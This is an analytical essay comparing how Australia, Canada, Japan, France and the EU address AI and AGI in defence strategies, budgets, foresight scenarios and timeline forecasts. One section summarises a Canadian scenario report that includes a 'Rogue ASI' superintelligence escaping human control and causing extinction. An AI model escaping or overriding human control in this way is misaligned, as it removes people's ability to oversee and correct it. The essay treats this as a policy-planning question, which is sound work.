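Two independent reviewers, a former defence minister and a former head of the armed forces, wrote the Australian Government's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023). In a short chapter on technology, they predicted that technology in general would "shape the changing balance of power". They named AI once in that chapter, alongside hypersonic weapons, as a field for joint work under AUKUS, Australia's defence pact with Britain and the United States. They were mainly concerned that Australia could no longer keep a broad technological lead over its neighbours and would have to look for narrower advantages.

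The Australian Department of Defence published its *National Defence Strategy* in 2024, almost a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The section "Technological advancement and disruption" covered missiles, nuclear weapons, satellites and cyberattacks, but not AI. The department expected the greatest military gains of the next decade to come from "better integrating existing and emerging technologies". AI was not among its six research priorities either, though it was still on the list of AUKUS projects.

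The next strategy, in April 2026, had a different tone. It stated that AI presented "the most significant potential for technological disruption in the coming years" (quoted in Harvey, *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*). It added that AI was already transforming war and changing the role of human decisions. Albanese quoted part of the sentence about disruption in his July speech on AI, then turned to propaganda aimed at young people and disinformation aimed at democracies.

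By calling AI the "most significant", the officials ranked it above other technologies, but they did not say how large the disruption would be. "The coming years" could mean 2028 or 2040. They also named no level of ability, so they neither gave a date by which they expected AGI nor named it as a possibility.

Their examples are machines that do particular military jobs faster. According to Harvey, they credited the American company Palantir with shortening the time Ukrainian forces need to find and strike a target. They also drew on the work of an Australian team that had gone to Ukraine to study the war. Laird notes in *Australia's 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) that they listed AI-enabled systems, hypersonic missiles and stealth drones among China's recent military advances.

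In August 2026 the Australian Department of Defence made AI a research priority. The priorities in its *Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2024) were hypersonics, directed energy, trusted autonomy, quantum technology, information warfare and long-range fires. The new ten-year list adds AI and undersea warfare, and no longer includes information warfare as a separate priority. That is a little surprising, because the head of the armed forces said the same day that AI had transformed the information domain, particularly through disinformation (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

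According to Information Age's *Australia unveils high tech defence roadmap*, officials wanted AI for "increased operational speed and enhanced decision-making". They thought the armed forces should prepare to use it in command, in targeting, and against cyberattacks and misinformation. They also planned research to monitor for disruptive technologies. They hoped to build a force in which people and autonomous systems had "complementary strengths", which implied that people would still be better than machines at some military work in 2036.

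### Where Australia's money goes

The Australian government plans to invest about A$425 billion in military equipment and infrastructure over the decade to 2035–36. Rough shares for the main areas can be calculated from the ranges Laird gives.

| Area | A$ billion over ten years | Share of total | Possible role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea warfare, including nuclear submarines | 94–130 | 22–31% | Analysing sonar, steering uncrewed craft |
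| Frigates, destroyers and other maritime forces | 62–77 | 15–18% | Detecting and tracking threats |
| Space, cyber and electronic warfare | 27–38 | 6–9% | Finding software flaws, sorting intercepted data |
| Command systems and intelligence | 14–19 | 3–4% | Combining information for commanders |
| Uncrewed systems | 12–15 | 3–4% | Navigation, recognising targets |

The last row overlaps with others because the uncrewed craft belong to the navy, army and air force. None of the areas is for AI alone, so the budget is a poor measure of how important officials think AI is. Software also costs little compared with a submarine, and engineers can add it to equipment already in service.

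*NDS 2026* (2026), a Strategist article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, compares cyber spending in Australia's 2024 and 2026 defence plans. Funding for Redspice, a programme to expand signals intelligence and hacking, rose from A$6.4–8.4 billion to A$10–15 billion. Officials now say the programme will use AI to handle growing amounts of data and to support both attack and defence. But officials halved the funding for securing the defence department's own networks.

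An official who expected AI to become far better at hacking within a few years would have good reason to increase this spending. Much of the Australian military's software is old and difficult to repair, and The Strategist warns that AI tools can already map its weaknesses very quickly. The department may have decided that money is better spent on attack than on repair. It has also adopted "zero trust", in which a network checks every user and device each time, even those already inside, and this may protect old systems more cheaply. Even so, the cut is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will be the most disruptive technology.

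### Canada's 2030 date

Canada's defence department published a strategy in 2024 to make the department and the armed forces "AI-enabled" by 2030. Officials acknowledged that their existing AI projects were fragmented, and planned to fix this with training, ethical rules and partnerships with companies and universities.

The 2030 date is a deadline for the department, much like the civilian target of 60 per cent of businesses using AI by 2034. It is not a forecast of what AI will be able to do by then. The department could meet the deadline with 2024 software, and could miss it even if someone had already built an AGI.

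In the defence policy of April 2024, *Our North, Strong and Free*, ministers named three trends that were making Canada less safe: climate change in the Arctic, autocratic states that challenge the international order, and new technologies that are changing how wars are fought. They promised $8.1 billion in new money over five years and $73 billion over twenty, for purchases such as early-warning aircraft and helicopters. They also promised to review the policy every four years, whereas Australia writes a new strategy every two. If the length of tasks AI can handle kept doubling every seven months, as METR had estimated by 2025, it would grow

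2^(24/7) ≈ 11-fold in two years and 2^(48/7) ≈ 116-fold in four.

Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a four-year review is clearly a weak way to keep up with it.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved to who makes the equipment. *Security, sovereignty and prosperity* (2026), from Canada's Department of National Defence, sets out a defence industrial strategy. Ministers want Canadian companies to win 70 per cent of defence contracts within ten years. They have also announced a research bureau, BOREALIS, to work on technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The strategy is weak evidence of what the department expects from AI, because there is little reason to forecast AI's abilities in a paper about suppliers. It does show that dependence on the United States now worries Canadian ministers at least as much as any particular technology.

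### Japan's seven uses and its rules for weapons

In December 2022, Japan adopted three national security documents, with plans to spend ¥43 trillion on defence over five years. The National Defense Strategy says uncrewed craft could be a "game changer" when combined with AI and crewed equipment. Its aim was for Japan to be able, by fiscal 2027, to take the lead in repelling an invasion and, about five years later, to stop one earlier and farther away.

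The defence ministry's first AI policy, in July 2024, lists seven uses:

- detecting and identifying targets
- collecting and analysing intelligence
- command and control
- logistics
- uncrewed craft
- cybersecurity
- office work

Japan's defence ministry gave the country's shrinking population as a main reason for adopting AI, and civilian officials later gave the same reason. The armed forces had recruited only about half the people they wanted in the year to March 2024.

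In June 2025 the ministry added guidelines for weapons and other equipment that use AI. They work in three steps:

1. Officials sort a proposed system by risk. It is high-risk if the AI's output affects the use of destructive force, for instance by choosing what a missile will hit.
2. They check whether a high-risk system could comply with international law. They do not allow lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement.
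3. They examine the design, including whether operators can control the system, whether it is reliable and whether people can understand how it works.

Australia adopted a similar policy in 2025. It requires a named officer to take personal responsibility for an AI system at each stage of its life, and people must be able to trace how the system turns inputs into outputs. Harvey points out a difficulty with tracing when engineers use machine learning to work out the rules for recognising a target, then install those rules in a weapon as ordinary fixed code. People can follow the code from input to output, but the reasons for the rules lie in a training process that may be much harder to inspect.

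Both sets of rules assume that a person can judge what the machine recommends. Harvey warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it, gets worse as fighting speeds up. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target may approve nearly all of them. The problem would grow if AI became better than the officer at the whole task, because the officer would be less able to spot a mistake and would have more reason to trust the machine. Japan's ban on weapons that kill without human involvement would still apply but would protect people less.

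In their yearly white papers, Japanese officials describe China's pursuit of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be used in every part of an army, including command. This would come closer to shifting the balance of power than anything on the ministry's list of uses, although it doesn't require AGI either.

The largest Japanese project of this kind is SHIELD, a coastal defence system of many cheap air, surface and underwater drones. The Cabinet set aside about ¥100 billion for it in the fiscal 2026 budget and wants it in place by March 2028. In October 2025, Takaichi announced that the government would revise all three security documents by the end of 2026, citing new ways of fighting as one reason. Those documents determine what Japan buys, so a change in what ministers expect from AI would matter more there than in the guidelines.

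### France's agency and supercomputer

France came closest to describing AI as a shift in power. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, presented a military AI strategy in March 2024 and compared AI's effect on warfare with that of the atom. He wanted France to lead Europe in military AI and rank among the top three countries worldwide.

Lecornu set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, with about €300 million a year, and put a former Google engineer, Bertrand Rondepierre, in charge. The agency builds tools for particular jobs, such as analysing images and helping drones navigate. France's military budget law for 2024–2030 provides €413 billion, of which about €2 billion (0.5 per cent) is for AI and about 13 per cent is for nuclear weapons. The budget does not reflect Lecornu's comparison, but this doesn't prove that he was exaggerating, since software is cheap.

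In September 2025 he opened Asgard, a supercomputer for classified AI work at a military site just outside Paris. It has no connection to the internet, and only French citizens with security clearance operate it. The ministry can use it to train models on data it would never send to a commercial cloud. Asgard is large for a military machine but far too small to train a frontier model, so it is probably meant to adapt existing models to military data.

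France's National Strategic Review of July 2025 warns of a particularly high risk of a major war in Europe by 2030, one that could involve France and its allies. That date is much more definite than any in the AI strategy. Macron announced the same month that he would bring forward spending increases because of Russia, with the yearly defence budget to reach €64 billion in 2027, and the government set out to update the military budget law. Faster progress in AI could make such a war more dangerous, but France would want more ammunition by 2030 however AI developed.

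The European Commission named seven priorities for European armed forces in its defence white paper of March 2025, *Readiness 2030*. One of them combined AI with quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare. Three weeks later, in the *AI Continent Action Plan*, the Commission predicted a leap towards AGI. If the whole Commission had believed that prediction, AI would probably have had its own priority, since a machine that matched human abilities would affect all seven. But the Commission mostly listed equipment that national governments, which run Europe's armed forces, already knew they lacked.

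### Dates for buying and fighting

The papers contain several dates, but none of them is for a level of AI ability.

| Government | Date | What officials expect or want by then |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2035–36 | A$425 billion of investment in equipment and infrastructure |
| Canada | 2030 | Armed forces and defence department that use AI widely |
| Japan | March 2028 | A network of coastal drones |
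| France | 2030 | Readiness for a possible major war in Europe |
| European Union | 2030 | Fewer gaps in ammunition, air defence and other equipment |

The aims in the table also don't mention general or human-level AI. The papers usually list functions, partly because armed forces can write contracts for functions they can test, but not for "a shift in the balance of power". A navy, for example, can order software that tells the sound of a submarine's engine from that of a whale, test it on recordings and refuse to pay if it fails.

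A list of modest-looking uses can also hide a large expectation. If AI found targets, planned supplies, flew aircraft and broke into enemy networks better than people could, the country that had it would be much stronger. Australian officials seem to have noticed this between 2024 and 2026, when they kept roughly the same list of uses but began to describe AI as the most disruptive technology of all. The war in Ukraine probably explains more of that change than forecasts of AGI do, since it gave officials concrete examples.

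The main exceptions to the pattern are the Australian sentence and Lecornu's comparison of AI with the atom. In both cases, officials said AI would change war profoundly but planned to spend most of their money on equipment they would have wanted anyway.

### Secrecy, slow purchases and American models

Officials know that rivals will read what they publish, so a public paper may leave out their most serious concerns. The 2023 Australian review, for example, went to ministers first in a classified version. A secret assessment might estimate when Chinese models will be able to attack Australian power stations, and publishing it would show Beijing what Australian intelligence knows. Outsiders also have difficulty judging progress. The Strategist notes that claims about Redspice's success rest largely on reports from the agency that runs it.

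Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Laird, Australian officials publicly predicted in the 2026 strategy that China would have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. They were willing to publish an alarming forecast with a number and a year, but did not do so for AI. Warheads may be easier to forecast, because satellites can photograph missile silos and reactors, and there is no comparable way to observe how capable next year's AI models will be. The officials may also have no agreed view on AI, even in secret.

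Slow procurement also makes the budgets hard to interpret. The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* points out that Australia's nuclear submarines, the government's largest ever investment, will not enter service until the 2030s. The first ones built in Australia are due in the early 2040s and should serve for about three decades, so the purchase assumes that a crewed submarine will still be able to hide in the 2060s. Much better AI could undermine that assumption by picking out faint traces of a submarine in data from thousands of sensors, though it can't find a signal that no sensor has recorded. But Australia chose these submarines in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and cancelling them now would mean years without a replacement. Continuing with them is therefore poor evidence that ministers have considered AGI and dismissed it.

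Australia's Department of Defence has tried to buy some technology faster. Its Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator usually limits projects to three years and ends those that stop looking viable or affordable. Harvey still thinks the mismatch in speed is serious, because AI changes within months while purchases have historically taken years. He adds that security clearances are slow, few Australians have the right skills, and the country has no large site for testing military AI.

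The best models come from American companies, so defence planners elsewhere depend on the United States for both the technology and much of what they know about it. Supporters of the American alliance see this mainly as an advantage. In The Strategist's *NDS 2026* collection of analysts' views, one contributor argues that Australia can use the unique access to intelligence and technology it gets from the alliance to become more self-reliant.

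That argument is strongest when access is secure. Australian officials define self-reliance as the ability to defend the country even with limited support from allies, but Harvey finds that they have not worked out what this means for AI. He cites Israeli defence officials, who concluded from the 2026 war with Iran that Israel needs its own systems in case political events in San Francisco cut off a commercial supplier. The American order that June to block foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models showed that Washington could also cut off access.

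France has gone furthest in preparing to lose access to American technology, but even its preparations rely on American companies. The American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange beat the French manufacturer Atos to the contract for the Asgard supercomputer, which runs on Nvidia chips. The US government could make those chips hard to replace but could not easily switch them off. The French armed forces ministry has signed an agreement with Mistral that lets the forces run the company's models on their own computers.

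## Scenarios from government foresight units

In May 2023, intelligence analysts in Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, thought AI was likely to make "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that would surprise governments. They wrote this in a two-page inventory of AI risks for official use, which a public inquiry, the Foreign Interference Commission (2024), later released. They also expected AI to displace many workers in several sectors, and regulators to keep falling behind. They did not mention AGI, and they called the intelligence of current systems "distinctly inhuman".

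Foresight units can speculate more freely in public because ministers don't have to endorse what they write. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, says in its reports that they do not necessarily represent the government's views. Staff in these units are the officials most likely to describe a world with AGI, if any do.

### How foresight analysts work

Analysts usually work in four steps. The examples come from Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025).

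1. **Scanning:** They collect early signs of change. One was that Phi-3, a 2024 model with 3.8 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion.
2. **Choosing drivers:** They pick the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, such as whether capable AI will run on ordinary phones.
3. **Building scenarios:** They combine possible outcomes into a few consistent stories. In one, amateurs and criminals run thousands of small models that no authority knows about.
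4. **Testing policies:** They ask how a policy would do in each story. The unit warned that rules aimed only at large models might not work.

That warning applies to the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Commission can designate a model below it, but only after someone has identified the model.

The drivers analysts choose largely determine what their scenarios can cover. If analysts don't treat AI's level of ability as uncertain, they won't write a scenario with AGI in it.

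### Canada's ranking of 35 disruptions

Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) ranks 35 events and conditions that could disrupt Canadian life. The government described the method in a written answer to Parliament, which openparliament.ca reproduces. The unit surveyed about 2,000 people in its network of experts and received 491 replies, 258 of them from federal officials. Respondents scored each disruption from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and estimated how many years it would be until it could occur, with 10 meaning ten or more. Three analysts spent about 11 months on the project, and outside costs were about $10,700.

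These ten had the highest combined scores.

| Disruption | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Average years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People cannot tell what is true | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2. Ecosystems collapse | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3. Emergency response is overwhelmed | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 5. Billionaires run the world | 5 | Outside top ten | 5 |
| 6. Artificial intelligence runs wild | 10 | Outside top ten | 6 |
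| 7. Vital natural resources are scarce | Outside top ten | 10 | 8 |
| 8. Downward social mobility is the norm | 6 | Outside top ten | 5 |
| 9. Healthcare systems collapse | Outside top ten | 3 | 6 |
| 10. Democratic systems break down | Outside top ten | 9 | 6 |

Policy Horizons Canada used "Artificial intelligence runs wild" to describe a future in which AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, society can't keep up, and most people don't understand where and how others are using it. This is milder than the loss of control the phrase suggests, and one could argue that it had already happened by 2026. The list of 35 disruptions does not include human-level AI, even as a wild card, the practitioners' term for an unlikely event with very large effects.

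The six-year average, which points to about 2030, is a weak forecast. The average would also be six if half the respondents had chosen two years and half ten, even though nobody expected six. The ten-year cap lowers the average for any disruption that some respondents thought was more than ten years away. The survey also asked when a disruption *could* occur, which can be earlier than when it probably will.

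The unit then named eight disruptions that it judged to deserve more attention than their scores suggested, including a civil war in the United States and the failure of antibiotics. AI was not among them, so in spring 2024 the unit didn't think its network was underrating AI, at least as it had defined the disruption.

### Four futures in which people still check the work

Policy Horizons Canada's 2025 report on AI has ten main insights, on subjects such as privacy, bias and children's data. None is about human-level AI. The unit mentions the idea of AI as an "extinction-level threat", but as a story that could make people mistrust the technology.

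Two later insights from Policy Horizons Canada went a little further. *AI could become more reliable and transparent* (2025) suggests that better reasoning could disrupt entry-level jobs for researchers, analysts and lawyers. *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025) describes a general-purpose agent that carries out multi-step tasks at any hour. Systems much weaker than AGI could do both.

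Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) turns 20 insights into four scenarios. Two of the illustrations, a train station and an insurer's letter to a customer, are dated 2035.

- In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and personal agents follow people through their day, and many have accepted the end of privacy.
- In "Wired for connection", people let AI companions manage their friendships and love lives.
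- In "Algorithms in the shadows", institutions rely on faulty AI, and people it harms can't find out who is responsible.
- In "Automation's ripples and riptides", AI transforms most workplaces, but most jobs are not entirely automated.

In the last of these, wages fall and jobs become harder to find, while many employees spend their time correcting AI's mistakes. One company lays off staff, finds that its new system doesn't work and begs them to return. The analysts warn that AI may not cure Canada's weak productivity, because the need for human review limits how fast work gets done. They also expect frequent cyberattacks and say that AI tools would be a powerful weapon for bad actors. Courts could fill up with disputes over automated decisions.

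These scenarios differ much more in how people use AI than in how capable it is. None of them includes AGI or superintelligence. That omission makes some sense for readers who run benefit offices and immigration services, because a faulty algorithm is the danger they are most likely to create themselves. But when the unit published the scenarios in February 2026, some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years, and a study that looks ahead to 2035 could have included one scenario in which they were right.

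### A workshop on superintelligence

Some of the unit's staff had already worked on such futures. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Policy Horizons staff ran two of the discussion groups.

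*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes five scenarios set in 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose them from the 30 possible combinations of three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three).

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
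| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but more reliable | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI | Sudden job losses, overdependence on AI | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people control | War between their owners | Agreements to reduce conflict |
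| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people control | Its owner becomes a tyrant | Checks on whoever controls it |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | An international effort to prevent it |

Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose dangers that governments had neglected, so this proportion is not their estimate of its probability. Although they thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, they included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

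They left out a world that has AGI but not superintelligence. They expected that stage to be very short, because a developer could immediately run many copies of an AGI at high speed. It may last longer than they expected, since the copies would compete for chips and some research depends on experiments that take time however clever the researcher is.

The report gives its authors' opinions, not the government's. But the workshop is the best evidence that officials near the centre of the Canadian government took AGI seriously enough to spend a day on it. It took place more than a year before ministers published a strategy that doesn't mention AGI.

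### The Precarious Precipice, from assumptions to policy

In this scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that AI keeps improving at about the pace of 2022 to 2026. By 2030 agents can do programming and engineering tasks that take an expert several hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots work in factories and in other specialised jobs. AI also speeds up AI research, but the remaining problems get harder, so a few abilities that AGI would need are still missing. Experts disagree about whether progress is slowing down or about to take off. People can mostly control the systems, and most countries have advanced models of their own.

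The assumption about task length already looks cautious. If METR's May 2026 figure of at least 16 hours doubled every seven months for four years, it would reach

16 × 2^(48/7) ≈ 1,860 hours,

or nearly a year of full-time work. The bottlenecks in the scenario could explain part of the difference, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota seem to have more dependable agents in mind than METR's measure requires. Even so, this part of their 2030 looks a lot like 2026.

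The economic effects follow from uneven adoption. Companies that are quick to adopt AI overtake their rivals and move into other industries. Growth is very high, but many people lose their jobs in occupations where software can replace a whole worker. Countries that are slow to adopt AI fall behind in wealth, and then in military power because they can't afford to keep up.

More groups can also carry out serious attacks, because capable models are cheap. In the most worrying example, AI helps one country find the nuclear missiles its rival keeps on submarines or trucks so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. The rival might then fear losing the ability to strike back, and either side could be tempted to attack first in a crisis.

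Governments that adopt too little AI fall behind, while those that adopt too much depend on systems that may fail together, and people gradually lose their say over the economy and politics. A country that chose a safe level of adoption on its own would fall behind those that adopted more, so limits would probably require an international agreement.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend stronger protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, common reliability standards for critical sectors, and help for people and countries that fall behind. They want governments to assess how much automation is safe and, if necessary, agree on limits. They also want governments to monitor AI research and be able to slow or pause work on AGI.

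Canada has begun some of the protective work, but its target of 60 per cent of businesses using AI has no upper limit or list of uses to avoid. Canada also has no legal power over the American laboratories where a sudden jump in AI capability would most likely happen.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia's science minister asked for advice on generative AI in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and received a report by the end of March. According to Australia's Chief Scientist (2023), the minister asked about the opportunities and risks of applying large language models, and related models that also handle images or sound, over the next two, five and ten years. The request was about applying a known technology, not what might replace it, although the ten-year horizon, to 2033, was long enough to consider AGI. *Generative AI* (2023), a summary from the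 Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), similarly focuses on adoption, regulation and competition between countries.

Australia's Treasury looks much further ahead in its 2023 Intergenerational Report, which projects the economy and the budget to 2062–63 and treats digital technology as one of five major forces. The report assumes that labour productivity will grow by 1.2 per cent a year, the average of the previous two decades. At that rate, output per worker would take about 29 years to rise by 41 per cent, the rough estimate given earlier of the gain from AI that does most cognitive work everywhere. But long-run averages are standard in such projections, so this assumption is weak evidence that Treasury officials had considered AGI and rejected it.

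In the EU, several bodies share this work. The Commission has published strategic foresight reports since 2020, its Joint Research Centre scans for early signals, and the EU institutions jointly produce a global trends report through the ESPAS network. That report comes out only about every five years. The latest edition, which looks ahead to 2040, was published in spring 2024, before the first reasoning models, and may not be replaced until about 2029.

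In 2018, the European Parliament's research service addressed superintelligence in *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection of four essays. The computer scientist Peter Bentley dismissed the fear as a myth, while the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that nobody could safely rule out the danger. The service did not choose between them. The collection appeared seven years before the Commission wrote of a leap towards AGI.

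### Traces in later policy

Australia has the clearest path from foresight to policy. ATSE's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023) links the rapid report to the government's June 2023 discussion paper. The consultation on that paper led to the ministers' January 2024 statement about risks to humanity and then to the proposed guardrails.

The foresight unit's influence is harder to establish in Canada. The 2026 national strategy contains several ideas that Policy Horizons Canada had published the year before, including certification as a way to build trust and the worry that AI could outpace decision-makers. But many respondents to the public consultation also asked for certification, and almost everyone who writes about AI says it is developing quickly. Four months after the scenarios came out, ministers forecast that AI would raise productivity,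 so they don't seem to have adopted the unit's doubts about it.

The workshop's main recommendation, to prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years, is not in the strategy either, though it has had more effect on outside commentary. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites the exercise and adds that more than 30 members of Parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority. It also answers the objection that Canada needn't plan for AGI because it won't build one, arguing that such a country has all the more reason to influence the rules while it still can. This is a persuasive case that Canada has an interest in the rules, but it doesn't show that Canada has enough power to change them.

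### Whether scenarios can guide a budget

Scenarios without probabilities are arguably no use for a budget. To compare preparing for AGI with building flood defences, a finance official needs to know how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be. The likelihood scores in the disruptions survey don't provide these probabilities, because a disruption that scores 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one that scores 2.

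Cass-Beggs and da Mota reply that a rough probability is enough. Even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5 per cent chance of arriving within five years, they argue, the effects would be so large that it would be irresponsible not to plan. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that monitoring and emergency planning cost $250 million over five years, that a disaster would cost Canada $1 trillion, and that the preparations would reduce the loss by 1 per cent, or $10 billion. The spending would pay for itself if the chance of disaster were above

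$250 million ÷ $10 billion = 2.5 per cent.

The official would then only have to decide whether the chance was higher than that. But if the preparations reduced the loss by 0.1 per cent, the chance would have to be above 25 per cent, and nobody knows which figure is closer. The argument also applies to other disasters. Respondents to the disruptions survey gave world war the highest impact score, and a government can't spend freely on every unlikely catastrophe. The 5 per cent argument is therefore strong for cheap measures like planning and monitoring, and much weaker for expensive ones.

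Practitioners can also reply that some policies are worth having in every scenario, so it hardly matters how likely each scenario is. Here is a rough test of five Canadian policies.

| Policy | AI Stall | Precarious Precipice | Superintelligence by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cyber defences | Useful | Very useful | Useful until it arrives, perhaps not after |
| Safety institute | Useful against misuse | Useful if it sees new models early | Useful only as a warning |
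| Retraining for workers | Probably enough, with income support | Too little | Of little use if AI does most work |
| Public supercomputer by 2031 | Useful | Useful, but late | Too late |
| 60 per cent of businesses using AI by 2034 | Useful | Raises output and dependence | Hardly matters |

Better cyber defences do well enough across the scenarios in the table that a finance ministry could fund them without deciding when AGI will arrive. The adoption target is harder to judge because it is a good policy if AI stalls but a risky one in the Precipice scenario. Ministers would need some view of which scenario is more likely to decide how hard to push adoption.

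## Independent assessments of whether these governments are prepared

In December 2025, Negele and colleagues concluded that Europe was not adequately prepared for AGI, which they thought could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Most government scenarios lack such a time frame, and ministers need one to decide how much preparation to fund.

A joint study by RAND and the Centre for Future Generations uses a definition of AGI that covers most economically useful cognitive work but no physical work. The study reviewed about 300 papers, government reports and industry analyses between July and November 2025, and excluded anything published later. Its core review covered only English sources, which is a limitation in a study of Europe. The French parliamentary report of 2024, for example, discusses AGI at length in French.

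### Where the window of 2030 to 2040 comes from

One of Negele and colleagues' main sources was a 2023 review by Epoch AI, which averaged forecasts of AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. Forecasts from explicit models gave about an 8 per cent chance by 2030 and 27 per cent by 2050. Forecasts based on personal judgement gave 25 and 57 per cent. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches about 18 per cent by 2040 in the model-based forecasts and 41 per cent in the judgement-based ones. Both figures are below 50 per cent, so they support the word "plausible" but don't make the window a best guess.

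Negele and colleagues then looked for obstacles that would stop progress before AGI and found none that clearly would. Developers had been using about five times as much computing power for training each year, and better methods had been making each unit of computing about three times as effective each year, which together amount to a fifteenfold yearly increase. Negele and colleagues also considered whether developers would run out of training data, electricity or money. They found that data centres might need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity, and that investors could lose patience.

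This leaves a gap in the argument, because developers could keep adding computing power and still not reach AGI. Models might get better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but stay unreliable at work that depends on unwritten knowledge. Negele and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the first International AI Safety Report's warning that AGI may require several fundamental changes of approach.

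Some of their evidence now looks too cautious. They expected AI to complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2031 if METR's trend continued. Starting from METR's May 2026 estimate of at least 16 hours, and keeping the old doubling time of seven months, the figure two years later would be

16 × 2^(24/7) ≈ 172 hours,

or about a month of full-time work by mid-2028.

### Other forecasts and what they measure

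Forecasters working in 2026 gave median dates from 2027 to 2050, largely for different things.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI. A weakly general system must pass a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a few other trials, and a general one must also control a robot that assembles a model car. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

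The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much harder standard. A commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median date |
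|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including the robot | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
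| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, does not predict whether progress up to 2030 will be slower, steady or much faster, so it gives no date to put in the table.

The experts' date of 2050 is easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and 2050 applies only if that happens. The panel also gave a 25 per cent chance, on the same condition, that it would happen by 2039. A rough overall estimate is therefore

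0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent by 2039, and 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent by 2050.

So even a panel that seems to expect AGI a generation from now gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within RAND's window, using a stricter definition than RAND's. The panel may also be underestimating AI progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, but METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

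The table can't show how much of the spread comes from the definitions, because the forecasters differ too. The survey of AI researchers is better evidence. Its median date for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, and for every *occupation* it was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The change of wording separated them by decades, which is also a reason not to trust either date very far.

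Forecasts can depend as much on who is asked and when. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review that Negele and colleagues used, 33 superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting political events) were asked in 2022 about AGI as Metaculus defines it, and gave it a 25 per cent chance by 2048. In 2026, Metaculus users gave it a 25 per cent chance by March 2028, twenty years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but 80,000 Hours also warns that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

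Their forecasts are not very stable either. The median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030 in February 2025. A year later it was April 2033, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and later in 2026 it was back to 2030. Users also expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be early 2030, several months before they expect the general AI that can build a model car. This mismatch may arise because different people answered the questions and medians can't simply be added, but none of these dates is reliable enough for a finance ministry to base a budget on.

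### RAND's three tests

Negele and colleagues tested whether European governments know what is happening in AI, whether they can influence it, and whether their plans would still work if AGI arrived.

The assessment used Britain as the benchmark for awareness. Britain's AI Security Institute and the ministry around it had at least 300 people working on AI policy and tracking the technology, according to a British government source. The EU AI Office started with less money, hired more slowly and had no defence mandate. France's INESIA can work on national security, but critics worry about rivalry between its member bodies. Germany had no such institute.

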